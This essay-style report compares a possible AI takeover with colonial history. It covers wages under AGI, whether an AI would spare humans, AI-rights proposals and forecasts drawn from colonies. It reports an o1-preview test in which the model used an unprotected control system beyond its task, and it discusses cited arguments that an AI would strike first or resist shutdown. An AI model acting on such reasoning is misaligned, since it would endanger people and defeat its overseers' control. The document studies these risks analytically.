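These figures assume that robots can do every job in the chain. Suppose instead that they can do 95 percent of the work that goes into each product and people have to do the rest. If every worker moved to the remaining 5 percent, output could grow about twentyfold before the economy ran out of people. Until then robots would be replacing people in most jobs, and afterward the economy could not grow further without more human work. The jobs that robots could not do would be extremely valuable.

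Some jobs may also stay with people because automating them costs too much. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a response to a paper on AI and wages, cites an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already perform. It found that in some cases employing people would remain worthwhile for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. However, the analysis considered systems adapted to particular tasks, and a general-purpose robot could spread its development cost over thousands of tasks.

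### Why a better worker might still trade

Economists have a well-known reason to expect people to keep working even if machines do everything better. A producer has a *comparative advantage* in a task if doing it means giving up less of something else than it would for another producer. Imagine an AI system and a human technician who can each do two jobs:

| | Chip designs per hour | Machine repairs per hour |
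|---|---|---|
| AI system | 20 | 10 |
| Human technician | 1 | 4 |

The AI is better than the technician at both design and repair. But in the time the AI takes to do one repair, it could make two designs, while the technician could make only a quarter of a design in the time they take to do one. So the technician has a comparative advantage in repairs.

Suppose the AI needs four repairs. Doing them itself would take 24 minutes, enough time to make eight designs. If it gives the technician four designs to do the repairs instead, it ends up four designs ahead. The technician also gains, because she gets four designs for an hour's work and could have made only one herself in that time.

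*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith, uses comparative advantage to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs. Computing power is limited, so each hour an AI spends on a job that people can do is an hour it can't spend on something more valuable. However, an article on the economics website Econlib acknowledges that comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides share the gains.

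### Why the wage might not buy food

Suppose the AI in the example costs $10 an hour to run. An hour of the technician's work saves it 24 minutes, worth $4, so it will pay her at most $4 an hour, or $32 for an eight-hour day. She can live on that if food, housing and energy cost her $20 a day.

Now suppose the cost of running the AI falls from $10 an hour to $1. The most it will pay her falls to 40 cents an hour, or $3.20 a day. The numbers in the table haven't changed, and she still has a comparative advantage in repairs, but she can no longer live on her wage. She also couldn't live on it if the AI still cost $10 an hour and living costs rose to $200 a day.

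If an AI forced a worker to work without pay but had to spend $20 a day on her upkeep, its net gain from her labor would be $12 a day when AI labor cost $10 an hour. If AI labor cost $1 an hour, it would lose $16.80 a day by using her.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works this out for a whole economy. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to do all useful work with enough computing power, and it assumes that computing power keeps growing. In the long run,

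wage = computing power needed to do the person's work × value of what that computing power could otherwise produce

In the example, this is 0.4 of an hour times $10, or $4. The formula is exact for people who do the same work as machines. People whose jobs machines have not taken over earn less than the formula gives, because otherwise automating their jobs would be profitable.

This seems to contradict the idea that each side should specialize, as the technician did. Restrepo explains that the AI side would be too large to leave any essential job to people alone. As output kept growing, a fixed number of human repairers would soon hold it back. Machines would therefore do repairs too, and the cost of a machine repair would set the price of a human one. The technician would then get the full $4 an hour, and the AI would gain nothing by hiring her instead of doing the repairs itself.

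Restrepo nevertheless expects total wages to be at least as high as they were before AGI, because workers could withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. In a competitive market, nobody could pay them less than that. People's share of all income would still shrink toward zero, because computing power would grow and the number of people would not.

That share would not shrink immediately. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could together perform about 10²¹ operations per second. The lowest figure the paper uses for one brain is 10¹⁵, or 8 × 10²⁴ for eight billion people. Computing power would have had to grow about 8,000-fold to match even that. The comparison is crude, since a machine may need much less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

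The zone without AGI also needs farmland and energy, which the AI economy would use too. Restrepo acknowledges that the guarantee fails if such resources are scarce, but expects AGI to increase their supply and notes that people would earn income from the land they own. Thompson and colleagues find the benefit to workers much less certain, because minerals are scarce and the owners of AI companies might become powerful enough to change how income is distributed.

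If an AI has its own goals, the argument's greater weakness is its assumption that people would keep what they own. Native peoples could refuse to work for settlers as long as they had land to live on, but settlers removed that option by taking the land.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, is more pessimistic because it treats land as fixed. It uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

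output = *A* × labor^*a* × capital^*b* × land^*c*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

*A* stands for technology. AI workers count as labor, and the wage is what one more worker adds to output. If labor and capital both grow *n*-fold while land and technology stay the same, the formula implies that the wage is multiplied by *n*^(−*c*). If *c* is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in AI workers and machines would cut wages in half, and a millionfold increase would cut them by three-quarters.

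Better technology could outweigh this, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. Barnett expects it to do so for a while after AGI arrives, but not forever, because physics limits how productive anything can be. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

If all workers were human, wages below subsistence would kill workers until labor was scarce enough for wages to recover. AI workers need only electricity and hardware, so they could keep working for wages too low to keep a person alive. Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Even then, people would not necessarily starve, since they could also live on dividends, welfare or charity.

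### Trading with ants

Grace (2023) argues in *We Don't Trade with Ants* that ants would be useful trading partners if people could talk to them. The paper responds to the argument that an AI wouldn't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar. Grace guesses that for $5 a day they would clean the floor of a small cafeteria, and they could also clear pipes and seal cracks that people can't reach. Humans can't make this deal because they can't tell ants what they want or get ants to keep a promise, but an AI could do both with people.

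Grace's reply is right about ants, but it does not show that people would always have something to sell. Grace admits that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to people, because ants can do some things better than humans, while machines might surpass humans at everything. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the hopeful view that even a vastly superior AI would leave small jobs to people because it has more valuable work to do. That version has the same gap, since a small job can pay too little to live on.

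Horses are a better comparison, because people could direct them and depended on their work for thousands of years. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts, but engines had become cheaper than feeding and stabling them, so fewer owners kept them for work. Most of the decline came from breeding fewer horses. Unlike horses, people can own property and vote, which puts them in a stronger position as long as they keep those rights.

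Grace also notes that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way, which saves the stronger side the effort of killing it. Native peoples made many agreements of this kind. But such a deal lasts only while the stronger side would lose more by fighting than it would gain by taking the land, as the Lakota learned when gold was found in the Black Hills.

### Institutions that no longer need people

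Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose out even if nobody plans it and no AI pursues its own ends or seizes power. In their view, economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they could not function without people. If machines become better than people at work, decisions and even companionship, competition will push companies and governments to rely on people less and less.

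In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make an economic argument by comparing AI with oil. A government funded by income tax gains when its citizens are educated and healthy, while one funded by oil can ignore them. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

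Oman's record shows that a government can look after people whose taxes it doesn't need. Norway has gone further, with an oil fund worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine reply that Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and that Oman's ruler spent money on the public partly because of the threat of revolt. They expect AI surveillance and drones to greatly reduce that threat, which would leave democracy as the public's main protection.

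Davidson raises a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If wages disappear, income will go to the humans who own the machines, and humans can also tax whatever the AIs earn. Davidson therefore expects a few people to become extremely powerful and most others to lose influence. Davidson thinks it about ten times less likely that all humans would lose control while AI did what its users intended. This argument is persuasive for obedient AI, but it does not address the AI in premise 4, which has its own goals and might not respect human ownership.

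Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts describe changes that reinforce one another but hardly consider that people might organize, strike or vote to stop them. That is a fair criticism of any forecast that simply extends current trends. But strikes lose force as employers find it easier to do without workers, so resistance would probably need to come early.

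Colonial history only partly supports the idea that institutions protect people because they need them. Bengal's peasants starved under a company that depended on their taxes, and Fijians kept their land even though the planters had other workers.

### Protection or delay

An AI's position would resemble that of the rulers in a colony of rule until robots could run the whole supply chain. If AI takes over most mental work soon, this period could last from a few years to a few decades, depending on how fast robots learn repair work and how quickly factories can build more of them. British rule in India lasted more than 180 years after the grant of Bengal's revenue, and the British never found a way to do without Indian labor and taxes. India therefore provides little evidence about how rulers treat people whose work they will soon stop needing.

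The northern Australian cattle stations are a closer parallel, because many owners tolerated Aboriginal families for decades but evicted them soon after their labor became unprofitable. That tolerance was weak evidence of how the owners would treat the families once their labor wasn't needed. Good treatment by an AI that still needed people would be even weaker evidence, because an AI that planned to remove them later would have a strong reason to cooperate until its robots could do their work.

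Human labor could nevertheless give people bargaining power for a time. In Restrepo's model, workers with a skill that machines lack can earn a large premium until machines acquire it. People would therefore have the most leverage to demand something lasting shortly before losing that leverage. The Gurindji, for example, began their strike while Vesteys still needed stockmen, and had their lease by the time cattle stations needed far fewer.

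But the lease depended on an Australian government that could overrule the station owners. Nobody could enforce a similar promise by an AI that had become stronger than every government. While the AI still depended on human labor, people would need to keep control of something it could not replace or seize, such as its power supply or the factories that make its chips. They would also have to agree to slow the building of robots, even though a company that bought one might recover the cost within months. Without such an agreement, human labor would probably delay but not stop an AI that wanted people's land and energy.

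## Whether an AI would want what people live on

Once robots could do all the physical work, human labor would be worth little to an AI with its own goals. If such an AI kept people alive for the same reasons colonizers kept native people alive, it would leave them in place only if removing them used up more resources than it could gain from what they occupy and use. Both amounts could be very different from those in New South Wales.

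### Why so many goals call for energy

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article by Salib and Goldstein (2026), gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. There are infinitely many primes, so the AI could always find more with another computer and the electricity to run it. An AI that wanted to prove theorems, or to protect itself against every conceivable danger, could also always use more resources. More energy, matter and space would help with all of these goals, even though none of them is about farmland or sunlight.

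The Sun is the largest nearby supply of matter and energy. Jessica Taylor points out in *On Eating the Sun* (2025) that it holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and that the physical limit on a computer's speed rises with the energy the computer contains.

But some goals are limited. An AI that wanted only the first million primes would soon finish. The argument needs at least one powerful AI with an open-ended goal, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has given several reasons to expect one. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. Its developer would consider it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also build a hardworking successor, because that could be the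 easiest way to get things done.

Yudkowsky adds that companies train AI to solve hard problems, which teaches it to persist. In a 2024 test, OpenAI told its o1-preview model to break into a program and retrieve a piece of text, but the program had failed to start. The model found an unprotected control system on the test computer, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had that copy print the text.

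This example is weaker than the others, because an AI can work stubbornly on a task and still stop when the task is done. The better argument is that if there are many powerful AIs and most have modest goals, a single one with an open-ended goal could still take whatever the others leave, unless they prevent it.

### Farmland, water and heat

People need fresh water, farmland, sunlight for crops and a temperature they can survive. An AI could use the same land for solar panels, mines and factories, and the same water for cooling. Farms and pastures cover more than a third of the world's land, so an expanding machine economy could hardly avoid them forever.

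Waste heat from an AI's machines could kill people even if the AI took no farmland. Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. The world now uses about 20 trillion watts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight, so this heat hardly affects the average temperature. But suppose an AI ran its factories on nuclear reactors and doubled the world's energy use every year. After six years, the heat would equal about 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, enough to warm the planet by roughly 2°C in the long run. After twelve years, it would equal about two-thirds of that sunlight, and the temperature would rise by tens of degrees. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway.

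People could die this way without anyone wanting them dead. Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares also take this danger seriously. In a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls climate damage from rapid industrialization more plausible and more important than an AI enclosing the Sun.

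### Earth's share of the sunlight

In his 2024 essay, Yudkowsky argues against the idea that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humanity, would have no use for Earth because the solar system is so large. In the essay's example, an AI builds a *Dyson sphere*, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. To keep life on Earth alive, the AI would have to leave a hole in the shell.

The size of the hole is easy to work out. From the Sun, the Earth looks like a disc with radius *R*, and the Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius is the distance *d* between them. The Earth therefore intercepts

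π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = (*R* ÷ 2*d*)²

With *R* = 6.4 million meters and *d* = 150 billion meters, the result is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. The same share of Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77, and he does not give that amount to everyone who could use it.

Keeping people alive could cost even less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. (Feeding them from farms takes far more, because crops turn only a small part of sunlight into food.)

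Christiano agrees that an AI would give up very little by sparing humans, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He guesses that killing everyone could increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people collectively spend far more than that on causes most of them care little about, such as treating fictional characters well.

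The two sides are looking at different quantities. Write *c* for the share of its resources that an AI would lose by sparing people, and *v* for the largest share it would give up to keep them alive. The AI spares people if

*v* > *c*

Since *c* is 4.5 parts in ten billion, an AI willing to devote a millionth of its resources to people could give up that share two thousand times over. But if *v* is zero, the AI will not give up anything, however small *c* is. Christiano thinks *c* is so low that almost any concern for people would be enough. Yudkowsky argues that a low *c* does not make *v* greater than zero. Similarly, Arnault can afford $77, but that does not mean he wants to spend it on any particular thing.

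Both points are correct, so the size of the Sun cannot settle the argument. The share of its resources that an AI would give up by sparing people also depends on how far it has spread. The figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion applies to an AI that can already use all the Sun's light. An AI still confined to Earth would give up nearly a tenth of the planet's surface by leaving farms and pastures alone. The share could therefore fall more than a hundred-million-fold as the AI spread through the solar system.

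A patient AI would care more about the long run. Ryan Greenblatt takes that view in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), written for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and would reduce what it could eventually reach by well under a billionth. Preserving the Earth's environment too would mean a larger reduction, but probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as programs might mean sacrificing only a trillionth, though many people would count that as being killed.

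### The case for the settler comparison

Yudkowsky argues that the economic theory of comparative advantage does not imply that Europeans would have grown richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land. He writes, "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on." In the same way, a superintelligence could probably get more from a beam of sunlight than from whatever people could make with that sunlight and sell back to it.

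Yudkowsky and Soares develop the case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its online supplement. In the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 5*, they argue that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. An AI might need power stations repaired or experiments run, but for each task it could design something that worked better than a person and used less energy. Its plans would therefore include people only if it wanted people in particular.

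The comparison understates the danger in one respect. Settlers had to make an effort to remove native people, either by fighting them or by getting a government to do it. An AI could remove people as a side effect of its growth, and would then have to make an extra effort to spare them. If it built a shell around the Sun, the Earth would freeze unless it did something to prevent that. If its reactors were heating the planet, it would have to slow down or put them elsewhere.

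### Whether slight concern would be enough

An AI might care about people a little. Developers train current systems largely on human writing and reward them for being helpful, so some concern for people could survive even if the training failed in other ways. Greenblatt also suggests that others, such as aliens the AI expected to meet, might give it something in return for keeping people alive. He thinks an AI that had taken over would be about 85 percent likely to have at least a small motive of some kind to spare people.

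Greenblatt is less hopeful about what a small motive to spare people would achieve. The AI might be impatient, it might be racing other AIs, or it might never get around to something that mattered so little to it. It might also kill many people during the takeover because it was not yet strong enough to win otherwise, and slight concern for them would not prevent that. He estimates that a takeover by AIs with goals of their own would have about a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people on average.

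These are guesses, as Greenblatt says. One commenter on the post accepted most of the reasoning but put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 percent. No experiment on today's systems could show which number is closer for a far more capable AI.

The best objection to relying on an AI's concern for humans is that the concern would have to be of the right kind. In the online supplement's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that many people who value nature would still get rid of mosquitoes that spread fatal diseases to children. An AI that valued humanity might similarly change it to remove what the AI disliked. An AI that cared about "people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world, or it might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, because they are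 the most numerous animals.

This is a persuasive argument that slight concern would rarely give people a good future, but a less persuasive one that they would die. In several of the supplement's examples, people survive under rules they would hate. Native peoples on Australian missions also lived under such rules, and recording only that they survived would leave out most of what happened to them.

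Competition is a more serious reason to doubt that people would survive. Suppose two AIs each double their factories every week, and one pauses for four weeks to avoid overheating the Earth. At the end of the pause, it has one-sixteenth as many factories as its rival. If the doubling time were a year, the same pause would leave it only about 5 percent behind. When growth is fast, a short pause can therefore decide which AI wins, even though the delay would make almost no difference to the winner in the long run.

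Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Beren Millidge raised a related worry in a keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025. If AIs copy themselves until resources run short, those that spend anything on other values may lose out to those that spend everything on growth. AIs could avoid this by agreeing not to race, and they might be better than people at making such agreements. But whoever can reach the land has to share the concern for the people living there, or at least enforce it. Officials in London worried about Aboriginal Tasmanians while settlers were already occupying the grazing country.

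### War, trade and AI rights

An AI that wanted land or electricity would not need to find and kill the last survivors to get it. Colonists took almost all of Tasmania without killing every Aboriginal person on the island. This is one reply to people who think removing humanity would be too difficult. A participant in a forecasting tournament, quoted in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, calls killing close to all humans "incredibly difficult." A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, leaves open whether the kind of AI the book describes could defeat humanity at all.

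Salib and Goldstein use a simple model of war to estimate what an AI would lose by trying to remove people. People and an AI compete for a fixed stock of resources. If they fight, the war destroys 20 percent, and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. Each side therefore expects to get 40 percent of the original stock on average by fighting, so both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than that.

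The same reasoning works for other odds. If the AI's chance of winning is *p* and the war would destroy a share *D* of the resources, the most that people could keep while the AI still preferred peace is

1 − *p*(1 − *D*)

With the original figures, people could demand up to 60 percent of the resources. That share would fall to about 21 percent if the AI were 99 percent sure to win, and to about 2 percent if the war would also destroy only 1 percent of the resources. People could demand less as the AI became stronger and its weapons did less damage.

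They might not need to demand much. Two percent is forty million times the Earth's share of the sunlight, and even a one-in-a-million risk of losing would be far worse for an AI that controlled the Sun than leaving the hole. But an AI with that much power could probably make the risk far smaller still. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from people much lower than one in a billion.

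Salib and Goldstein want people to use the time before that happens. Under present law, companies own their AI systems and can delete or retrain any that turn out to have the wrong goals. An AI with such goals has good reason to strike first, and so do the people who expect it to. The article illustrates this with the following payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
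| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although they could have had 3,000 each. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. A treaty would not solve it, because if either side destroyed the other, no court would be left to enforce the treaty.

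Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful attack is worth. A right not to be switched off would not be enough by itself, because it gives people nothing in return and they could later take it away. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private, since those rights could quickly change the balance of power.

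The calculation ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more trades, but this is true only if the impatience is very slight. If an AI valued each trade 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series of trades would be worth only 3,000 to it, and it would attack. In this example, trade prevents an attack only if the value falls by less than 0.06 percent from one trade to the next.

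The larger weakness is that people need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people might have it for a long time if the supply of computer chips limits the AI's growth, because people can work without chips. But people need energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that if energy is the limit, the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark."

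Trade also gives each side a reason to keep its promises only while it expects the other to keep them. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), argues that such trust would be especially hard to establish between people and AI. Nobody can reliably measure an AI's abilities or read its intentions, so both sides could misjudge who would win a conflict, and a promise made while they were evenly matched might not hold after one pulled ahead. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence, for example between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities with a long history of commerce, but neither of those groups was about to become far stronger than the other.

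*Against Coercion* (2026) would give AIs more. It argues that a superintelligence would take over mainly because people can turn it off, and therefore proposes giving an AI inalienable ownership of the computing power it runs on and of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how it behaves. The worry is that people would lose their last means of stopping a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict and the law has ways of balancing them, so an AI could have rights and people could still shut it down after due process. That might make an AI of roughly human ability more willing to cooperate, but it would not help against one that had stopped obeying courts.

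### Places where nobody lives

An AI could also get energy and materials without displacing anyone. The solar system has plenty of both, and machines don't need air, farmland or people nearby. Even on Earth, covering the whole Sahara with solar panels would supply roughly twenty times as much energy as the world uses now, and only a few million people live there.

Growth would soon use up that room. An AI economy that started with today's energy use and doubled it every year would outgrow the Sahara in less than five years, and would then have to expand into the oceans, inhabited land or space. The AI would also begin on Earth, where people have built ports, mines and power lines, usually close to where they live.

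Soares objects more generally that an AI does not have to choose between asteroids and the Earth, because it can use both. An indifferent AI would use up the Earth's living things if it got more energy from them than it spent on collecting them, no matter how much energy it had elsewhere. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning everything alive on a square meter of land yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on it. But the AI could collect that energy only once, and Christiano calls the gain a rounding error compared with the benefit of industrializing quickly.

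Soares also argues that an AI would not want to leave people unsupervised, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival. This would apply even to an AI that worked entirely in the asteroid belt. But the AI could deal with this by seizing the factories that make advanced chips and watching for new ones. In a reply to Soares's essay, another commenter argues that even several superintelligent police officers per person would use little energy compared with what people need to live. People would then lose self-rule but stay alive.

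*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a similar future. If AIs cared about humanity as much as people would care about an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses, they would not let humanity die out when they could save it safely and with few resources. They might still keep nearly everything else for themselves.

### Which kind of colonizer an AI would resemble

An AI with its own goals could come to resemble any of the three kinds of colonizer, depending on facts that nobody knows yet.

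| Closest comparison | What the AI would want | Facts that would make the comparison apt |
|---|---|---|
| Colony of rule | Work or goods that only people could supply cheaply | Robots cannot yet run the whole supply chain, or chips are much scarcer than energy |
| Settler colony | Energy and land across the whole Earth | Its goals are open-ended, it grows quickly on Earth, and it is impatient or competing with other AIs |
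| Resource enclave | Particular sites, such as mines, power plants and chip factories | Its goals are limited, or most of its growth takes place in space |

Living near an enclave can be as bad as living on land that settlers want. The Banabans lost their island to phosphate mining, and the Chagossians lost theirs because its position suited a military base. Christiano mentions an AI that wants to turn specifically the Earth into one giant data center. That AI would want the whole planet as its site, and people would be displaced as the Banabans were, but without anywhere like Rabi, the Fijian island where the Banabans were resettled. An AI that needed a few hundred square kilometers and then left for the asteroids might displace no more people than a large dam does.

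The number of AIs may matter as much as their goals. A single AI in secure control could safely wait a month, move its reactors into space and leave the Earth habitable, if it cared at all. Several AIs racing each other would be more like settlers on a frontier, where each farmer who held back left the pasture to somebody else. The most aggressive AI could then determine what happened to the Earth, even if most of the others would have preferred to spare it.

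The same AI could also change from one kind of colonizer to another as it grew. Once it had robots and no longer needed people's work, it would most resemble the settlers, because it would still get nearly all its energy and materials from the planet people lived on. If it later moved most of its industry into space, the Earth would become a negligible part of what it owned, and even slight concern for people might be enough to protect whoever was left.

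People would be in the most danger during the middle period, when their labor was no longer needed and sparing them still meant giving up a lot. An AI whose industry doubled every year might need the Earth's surface for only a decade or two, whereas sheep farmers and their descendants wanted the same pasture for generations. But a decade or two would be long enough for that industry to make the planet too hot to live on.

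## Using the two categories in a forecast

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) appears to be the first systematic collection of reference classes for catastrophe from superhuman AI. The classes include animal species after humans arrived, other threats to human survival, earlier inventions, governments and corporations, faulty products, and accidents with existing AI. Depending on how one chooses and combines them, the estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from one in 10,000 to one in six, and the estimated share of humanity's resources that AI would control ranges from 5 to 60 percent.

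The list doesn't include colonies. Freitas-Groff considered figures on the disappearance of indigenous peoples, such as a projection that 90 percent of minority languages will die out, but dropped them because much of what they measure is absorption or assimilation. That is a good reason to leave them out of an estimate of extinction, but a weaker reason to leave them out of the estimate of resources, since the land native peoples lost to colonizers is a fairly direct measure of a takeover.

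### How forecasters have used conquest

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the animal species, and the extinction rate for them depends heavily on which newcomers are grouped together. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and the other seven have apparently driven nothing to extinction. The rate falls from 50 percent to about 6 percent if the comparison is with the arrival of an average great ape, and to 0.1 percent if it is with an average species among the roughly 450 primates.

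A forecaster could also count by deaths. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* defines a catastrophe as an event that kills 1 percent of the world's people within a decade, and finds 11 since 1500, a rate of about 2 percent a year. None of the five clear settler colonies would meet this definition. Even on the high estimate, Australia's Indigenous population fell by 2.4 million over 140 years, and 1 percent of the world's people was already about ten million in 1800. This measure suits a forecaster who cares only about the number of deaths, but a small people could disappear without affecting it.

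Colonial history has had more influence on the question of whether an AI could take over at all. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that an AI would not need godlike technology to do so. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand men, had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, although his enemies sometimes had more cannon.

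Readers including Matthew Barnett, who later wrote Epoch AI's paper on wages, replied that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox had probably killed the Inca emperor, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Africa, where people had long lived with the same diseases, Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption," then withdrew it after reading three long histories. Albuquerque had no help from epidemics, and Kokotajlo argued that even a 90 percent loss of population would have left the Aztecs and Incas far outnumbering the Spanish.

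A state that loses a large part of its people also loses commanders and harvests, so counting the survivors understates the damage. This objection seems stronger for Peru than for Mexico, where Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage and found his main allies before smallpox reached the capital.

All three men wanted tribute, trade or labor, so their conquests belong with the colonies of rule. They also depended on local people. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native allies. Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as a mainly diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next. An AI that took over this way would need human help until it had won. That need would not protect its helpers afterward, since the Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies.

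These cases show that a small force can conquer a large one, but not how often it does. When someone asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered the Americas, found little and starved. He did not know how many had failed elsewhere. He had anticipated the charge of cherry-picking by explaining that he started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted a third such conqueror from the same period, and then found Albuquerque. That is some evidence of a pattern. But the three men came from neighboring kingdoms and made their conquests within about 25 years of each other, and Pizarro probably learned from Cortés, so they are much less than three independent cases.

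Some people who warn about superintelligence collect as many historical precedents as possible. They may compare AI both to the settling of Australia and to the Scramble for Africa, in which European states divided most of the continent among themselves in the late nineteenth century. The weaker side lost control in both cases, but Aboriginal Australians became a small minority in their own country, while most African peoples did not. Anyone who uses both examples to forecast whether people would still be living on their land after an AI takeover has to decide how much weight to give each.

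### Counting the outcomes

Excluding the three resource enclaves, this report has described 16 colonies, which are enough for a worked example. India, Java, Nigeria, the Congo, central Mexico and Peru are colonies of rule. Mainland Australia, Tasmania, the United States, Canada and New Zealand are settler colonies, and so is Fiji if judged by what the planters wanted. The four African colonies with large settler interests (South Africa, Algeria, Southern Rhodesia and Kenya) could go in either group, so the table counts them both ways.

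"Severe" population loss here means that, on most estimates, the native population had fallen by at least half at its low point. The table also separates lasting from temporary loss of self-rule. It includes the loss of a majority because premises 1 and 2 of the argument about AI are about majorities.

| Outcome for the native people | All 16 | Settler colonies, with the African four (10) | Colonies of rule, without them (6) | Settler colonies, without the African four (6) | Colonies of rule, with them (10) |
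|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost self-rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Never regained it | 44% | 50% | 33% | 83% | 20% |
| Severe population loss | 44% | 50% | 33% | 83% | 20% |
| Became a lasting minority | 31% | 50% | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Extinction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Mexico and Peru are hard to classify. They count as never having regained self-rule, because people of Spanish descent took over at independence, though most Mexicans and Peruvians today have native ancestors. They also count as having kept their native majority, because native people still outnumbered everyone else when Spanish rule ended.

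The first row is 100 percent by definition. The second and third rows are identical because the seven peoples who lost at least half their population are the same seven who never regained control. None of the seven had immunity to Eurasian diseases.

Moving the four African colonies raises the settler rate of severe loss from 50 to 83 percent and widens the gap between the two groups from 17 percentage points to 63. Moving Fiji to the colonies of rule as well would raise the settler rate to 100 percent. Fiji counts as much in this table as India, despite its small size. The figures for becoming a minority change less, because the rate for colonies of rule is zero wherever the African colonies are placed.

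A forecaster shouldn't conclude from the last row that extinction is impossible. For outcomes that have never happened, Freitas-Groff uses a standard correction, which starts from a mathematical assumption called a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior and gives

estimated rate = (number of times it happened + 0.5) ÷ (number of cases + 1)

With no extinctions in 16 cases, the formula gives 0.5 ÷ 17, or about 3 percent. Under the first way of splitting the list, it gives 4.5 percent for the ten settler colonies and 7 percent for the six colonies of rule. When there are no extinctions, the estimate depends mostly on the number of cases, so colonies of rule look more dangerous only because there are fewer of them.

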